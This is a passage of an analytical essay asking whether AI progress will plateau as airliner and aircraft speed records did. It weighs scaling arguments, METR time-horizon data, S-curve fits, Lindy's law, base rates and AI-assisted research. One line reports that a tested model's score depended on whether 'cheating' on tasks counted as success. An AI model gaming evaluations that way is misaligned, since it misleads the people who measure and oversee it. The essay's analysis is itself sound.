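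As with airliner speeds, a physical effect made further gains in clock speeds harder, and manufacturers improved something else. But computing power kept growing because many tasks, including training AI models, can run on several cores at once. The plateau in clock speed therefore didn't prevent the growth of AI.

Cegłowski's third reason has also held up poorly for computing. He thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. Ten years later Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times that investors and businesses were expected to spend a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure. Whether a technology is good enough depends on what people use it for, so a new use can revive demand for higher performance. Nobody has found a comparable new use for faster airliners.

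### A trend that ends without warning

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the comparison to AI in 2024, in an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their target was the belief that scaling, which means improving AI models by increasing their size, training data and computing power, would continue to work for many more orders of magnitude. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No exponential trend continues forever.
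2. Some trends stop suddenly, and the trendline gives no sign of it beforehand. Aircraft speeds and clock speeds are the examples.
3. Those two trends stopped when companies no longer found it worthwhile to continue them, and such business decisions are hard to predict.
4. AI companies will face the same decision about scaling.
5. So scaling may have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or it may already be over.

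The second premise is the most important, and the speed records support it, because they were rising fastest about a decade before the last one was set. The third premise is weaker. Narayanan illustrated the comparison with a chart of record speeds, but the essay attributes the halt to the market's preference for fuel efficiency over speed. That explains why airliners stopped getting faster but not why the records stopped, since military aircraft set the records and airlines' fuel bills didn't affect them. The essay also dates the halt to the 1970s, when the records stopped, although airliners had reached their present speed by 1958. Both trends did flatten, so they still support the warning against extrapolation, but only the airliners are good evidence that trends end through business decisions.

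Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that nobody can tell from the trend how much scaling is left. Narayanan went further in May 2024, when he thought scaling had more likely than not already run out. That claim needs evidence about AI itself, and the essay offers some. Scaling laws, the regular patterns that made people confident, predict how well a model guesses the next word, but not which new abilities will appear. Training data was also running short. YouTube holds 150 billion minutes of video, or about 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) if each minute has 150 spoken words. That is twice what Meta's Llama 3 model trained on, but much of the video is music, still images or game footage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected that removing duplicates and poor material would cut the remainder at least tenfold.

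They also thought that companies had little reason to build larger models, because cost limited customers more than the models' ability did. OpenAI charged a quarter as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the company's largest model and cost a fifth as much. However, they expected the computing power spent on training, one of the three ingredients of scaling, to keep rising, because smaller models need longer training to perform as well as larger ones. The smallest Llama 3 model took 20 times as much computation to train as a first-generation Llama of about the same size.

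### What happened after 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were having trouble with their next models. Olson thought AI was reaching the flatter part of an S-curve, and she too compared it with airliners. She argued that a plateau in one measure leads to progress in others, writing that aviation "did not stall, it transformed". She hoped a pause would give businesses and regulators time to catch up.

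By December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which they wrote with Ströbl, called it "premature" to declare model scaling dead. They thought "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, which had used most of the readily available data, but that new ideas might revive it. They also expected rapid short-term gains from inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question, for example by letting it reason first.

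They expected those gains to be large in mathematics and coding and small in writing or translation, partly because answers in mathematics and coding are easier to check. One form of inference scaling generates answers until an automatic checker accepts one. If the checker makes mistakes, each extra attempt is another chance for it to accept a wrong answer, and in many realistic coding tests performance peaked after about ten attempts and then fell. Reasoning models were also still poor at acting as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. On a test of reproducing the results of research papers, an agent running OpenAI's o1-mini scored 24 percent, while one running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored 38 percent. Narayanan and colleagues thought this would be fairly easy to fix, partly by training models on feedback from the tools they use.

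Since then AI has improved quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

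Percentage scores are poorly suited to detecting a plateau because they can't go above 100. ARC-AGI-2 scores, for example, will soon level off whether or not AI keeps improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids much of this problem by combining many tests into one open-ended scale. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above that trend.

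These results rule out a plateau in capability that began in 2024. They are weaker evidence on whether scaling ran out, because AI can improve through better data, new training methods or longer reasoning even if larger models bring little benefit. Companies no longer publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily separate these causes. Narayanan may have been right in May 2024 about the method that had driven progress until then, but anyone who took his view as a forecast that AI would stop improving was wrong. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, a forum post that cites the aircraft and processor comparison, calls the choice of measure a very basic issue, and the assessment of the 2024 argument depends on that choice.

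By June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were describing AI in *AI as Normal Technology* as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". This view can be true even if scaling hasn't ended. In December 2024 they had argued that AI's effects on society depend mainly on how quickly companies build products and people adopt them, and higher test scores do little to settle the pace of either.

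## Do the differences between aircraft and AI undercut the argument?

The precedent might support three claims: that a steep trend can stop without warning, that such stops are common, and that AI progress will stop soon. The differences between aircraft and AI hardly affect the first claim, because it depends on how growth curves behave. They matter much more for the claim that AI progress will stop soon, because the precedent supports it only if the causes that halted airliner speeds also apply to AI.

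### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. For growth that starts at 1 and levels off at a ceiling, K, the formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

where N is the quantity measured and t is the time elapsed, counted in initial doubling times.

| Doubling times elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
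| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doubling times, anyone whose measurements are off by 10 percent can't tell the three cases apart. After seven, the ceiling of 100 is obvious, but the ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the result by only 11 percent.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at 5 percent of its ceiling grows only 5 percent more slowly than it did at the start, which would be very hard to detect in AI data. Yet an exponential extrapolated from that point would reach the ceiling after just over four more doublings. A trend in any technology can therefore look exponential shortly before it slows.

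### The sigmoid that failed

Much of the argument about AI's curve concerns the 50 percent time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. In an update to its method, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 197 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023.

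METR doesn't fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to these data. It sees no slowdown, and says that small differences in early data can "yield wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025. They presented the argument at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

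Their curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it has an extra parameter and they chose it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. METR uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts equally for every model. In the horizon itself, a 10 percent error is 12 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon and 24 seconds for GPT-4. After squaring, the 12-minute error counts 900 times as much as the 24-second one, so the last few models largely determine the curve.

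Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026). He gives first place in a list of premature predictions that a trend would level off to a paper by "a team from Wharton", because the next model released beat its forecast. He doesn't name the paper in his text, but it is almost certainly this one. Its three authors, two of whom have Wharton addresses, posted it in February 2026, and it uses METR's data.

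He is right about the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling would have been at most about four and a half hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is above the implied ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to the chart in December 2025, had already reached about five hours, but it wasn't among the 15 models in the fit.

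Ge and colleagues also made a better argument, which this failure doesn't refute. They split capability into a base model and a reasoning ability that multiplies it, each with its own S-curve. As long as new S-curves keep arriving, their product can keep growing quickly after older ones flatten. Speed records grew similarly as jets replaced propellers. On this view, AI will plateau unless someone finds another advance as large as reasoning, and we can't tell from past data whether anyone will. They said they were offering a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also considered plausible.

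Their two-part model diverges from METR's exponential only after about July 2026, and by then the measure was becoming unreliable. METR says it has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which would suggest a plateau, and over 270 hours if it counted as success, which would suggest an explosion.

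The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though some assumptions changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent error could still hide the first signs of a ceiling.

### Lindy's law

When there is no good theory of what drives a trend, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the assumption that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. The Astral Codex Ten post dates AI's current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The trend will end within two years only if at least seven-ninths of it has already passed, which has a probability of 1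 − 7/9, or about 22 percent.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend's start date. Alexander counts from the last change in the trend, and the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 might be such a change. That would make the trend 20 months old in May 2026 and raise the chance of it ending within two years to 55 percent.

Aircraft speed records look like a bad failure for the rule. In 1970 they had been rising for 67 years, since the first powered flight in 1903. The chance that they would stop by 1976 was therefore 1 − 67/73, or 8 percent, and the last record came in 1976. (Starting the clock in 1956, when the records began to rise much faster, gives 30 percent.)

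But a rule that gives such a trend an 8 percent chance of stopping that soon implies that about one in twelve will. People discuss aircraft speeds because they stopped rising, and a case chosen for its outcome can't show how often that outcome occurs. A fair test would collect trends of the same age without looking at what happened next, and count how many ended. Alexander's examples have the same weakness. He chose falling birth rates and the growth of solar power because official forecasters kept wrongly predicting that they would level off.

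### How often do trends stop?

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) comes closest to a fair count of plateaus. It covers 11 series, from the efficiency of farm tractors to the length of bridges, but doesn't include flight speed. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. One 19-year plateau came after lasers had raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years.

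Eighteen stops in about 460 years of progress is an average of one every 26 years, which implies about an 8 percent chance of a stop in any two years and 18 percent in any five. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 22 percent chance of stopping within two years and a 42 percent chance within five. By both methods, a stop is likely eventually but has a less than even chance of happening within five years.

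These base rates are rough. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. It took the series from a 1981 book and from its own research into sudden jumps in technology, so they aren't a random sample. Two of the 18 plateaus, both in particle accelerators, were only slowdowns. At least three others were still going when the data ended, so the true average is longer than 21 years. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for comparing technologies. Cruise speed went through fewer than two doublings between the DC-3 and the 707, while METR's time horizon for AI doubled about 13 times in seven years.

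Still, all 11 series contain at least one plateau or marked slowdown, which is good evidence that long stops are common. Many of the plateaus ended, often after decades.

### Do the same causes apply to AI?

Wave drag rises steeply near Mach 1, and nobody has found a comparable threshold in AI. The known physical limits on AI are supplies of power and chips, which tighten more gradually. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, but slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding growth back. These constraints point to a slower expansion rather than a sudden halt.

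The lack of a known threshold weakens the case that AI progress will stop soon, but it also makes a stop harder to foresee. Alexander thinks a smart engineer could have calculated the top speed of the last generation of engines. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for AI, because there is no theory of why scaling works.

Rising cost is a closer parallel. Under the scaling laws, each further cut of a given percentage in a model's prediction errors requires multiplying the computing power by a constant factor, so each cut costs more than the last. Companies also spend more on inference scaling, which means using more computation for each task when a model runs. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that inference scaling has probably sped up AI progress, and that some models keep improving when given far more computation per task than they used in training. This extra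 computation postpones diminishing returns but makes each answer more expensive.

However, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate the cost halves every 14 weeks, whereas the fuel burn of new jets took about sixty years to halve. A falling price for existing performance doesn't prove the next gain is affordable, since flying at Mach 0.85 also became cheaper while Mach 2 stayed expensive. But at Roodman's rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Concorde's fuel use per seat never fell that fast. As long as AI prices keep falling at roughly this rate, cost is a weaker reason to expect a plateau in AI than it was in aviation.

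Airlines were satisfied with existing speeds, but AI's customers have more to gain from better models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Demand is also growing, as near-daily AI use has more than doubled (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Many people may already have all the capability they need for simple tasks. But a model that could replace skilled staff would still have a far larger market than a flight that saves passengers 17 minutes, so this difference also weakens the argument.

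Public opposition does not undercut the argument, because data centres face it too. Voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Companies can still build elsewhere, much as Concorde could still fly supersonically over the ocean, but they have fewer sites to choose from.

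Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing that governments should be able to block risky training and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The power to block training could stop the trend, while the wait, at about half to two-thirds of METR's recent doubling time, would only slow it.

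Fast progress may even increase public opposition to AI. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped build support for a slowdown. So a steep trend could provoke the regulation that ends it, and extrapolating the curve would not show when.

Aircraft makers stopped competing on speed and competed on fuel use and price instead. AI companies already compete on price, which is partly why prices fall so fast, but they still compete on capability too. The two models at the top of Epoch's index come from rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. That could change if customers stopped paying extra for the best model, which can happen quickly. Airlines welcomed the Sonic Cruiser in 2001 but had lost interest by the end of 2002. Rivalry over capability is therefore evidence against a plateau now, but weak evidence about the next decade.

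### AI that helps to build AI

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, whereas a faster aircraft didn't help engineers design the next one. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program that trains AI models, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a single task with an easily measured result, so the gain on research as a whole could be much smaller.

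METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

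Faster research also doesn't remove a ceiling. On a logistic curve, doubling the growth rate only halves the time it takes to get close to the ceiling. To avoid a plateau, AI would have to help find new methods with higher ceilings, and current models are weaker at that kind of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

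Limited computing power could be another obstacle, because some improvements to training methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this counts against runaway self-improvement, though probably only a little. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. AI's role in its own development weakens the claim that progress will stop soon, and makes the timing of any stop even harder to predict from the past trend.

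### Capability has no single speedometer

An aircraft has one speed, but an AI model can be ahead at one kind of work and behind at another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The larger gap is between tasks a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Judgement is harder to train because success is often vague or slow to confirm.

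*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the checkable tasks give a misleading picture. Naam compares benchmark horizons at an 80 percent success rate with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. His benchmark figures are estimates converted from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which also agrees with Epoch's finding that the top models fall short on real work.

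A plateau in one ability therefore wouldn't mean that AI as a whole had stopped improving, which weakens any argument that infers a general halt from a single plateau. Partial plateaus also become more likely, because each ability can reach its own limit. AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years while its judgement about which research to pursue barely changed.
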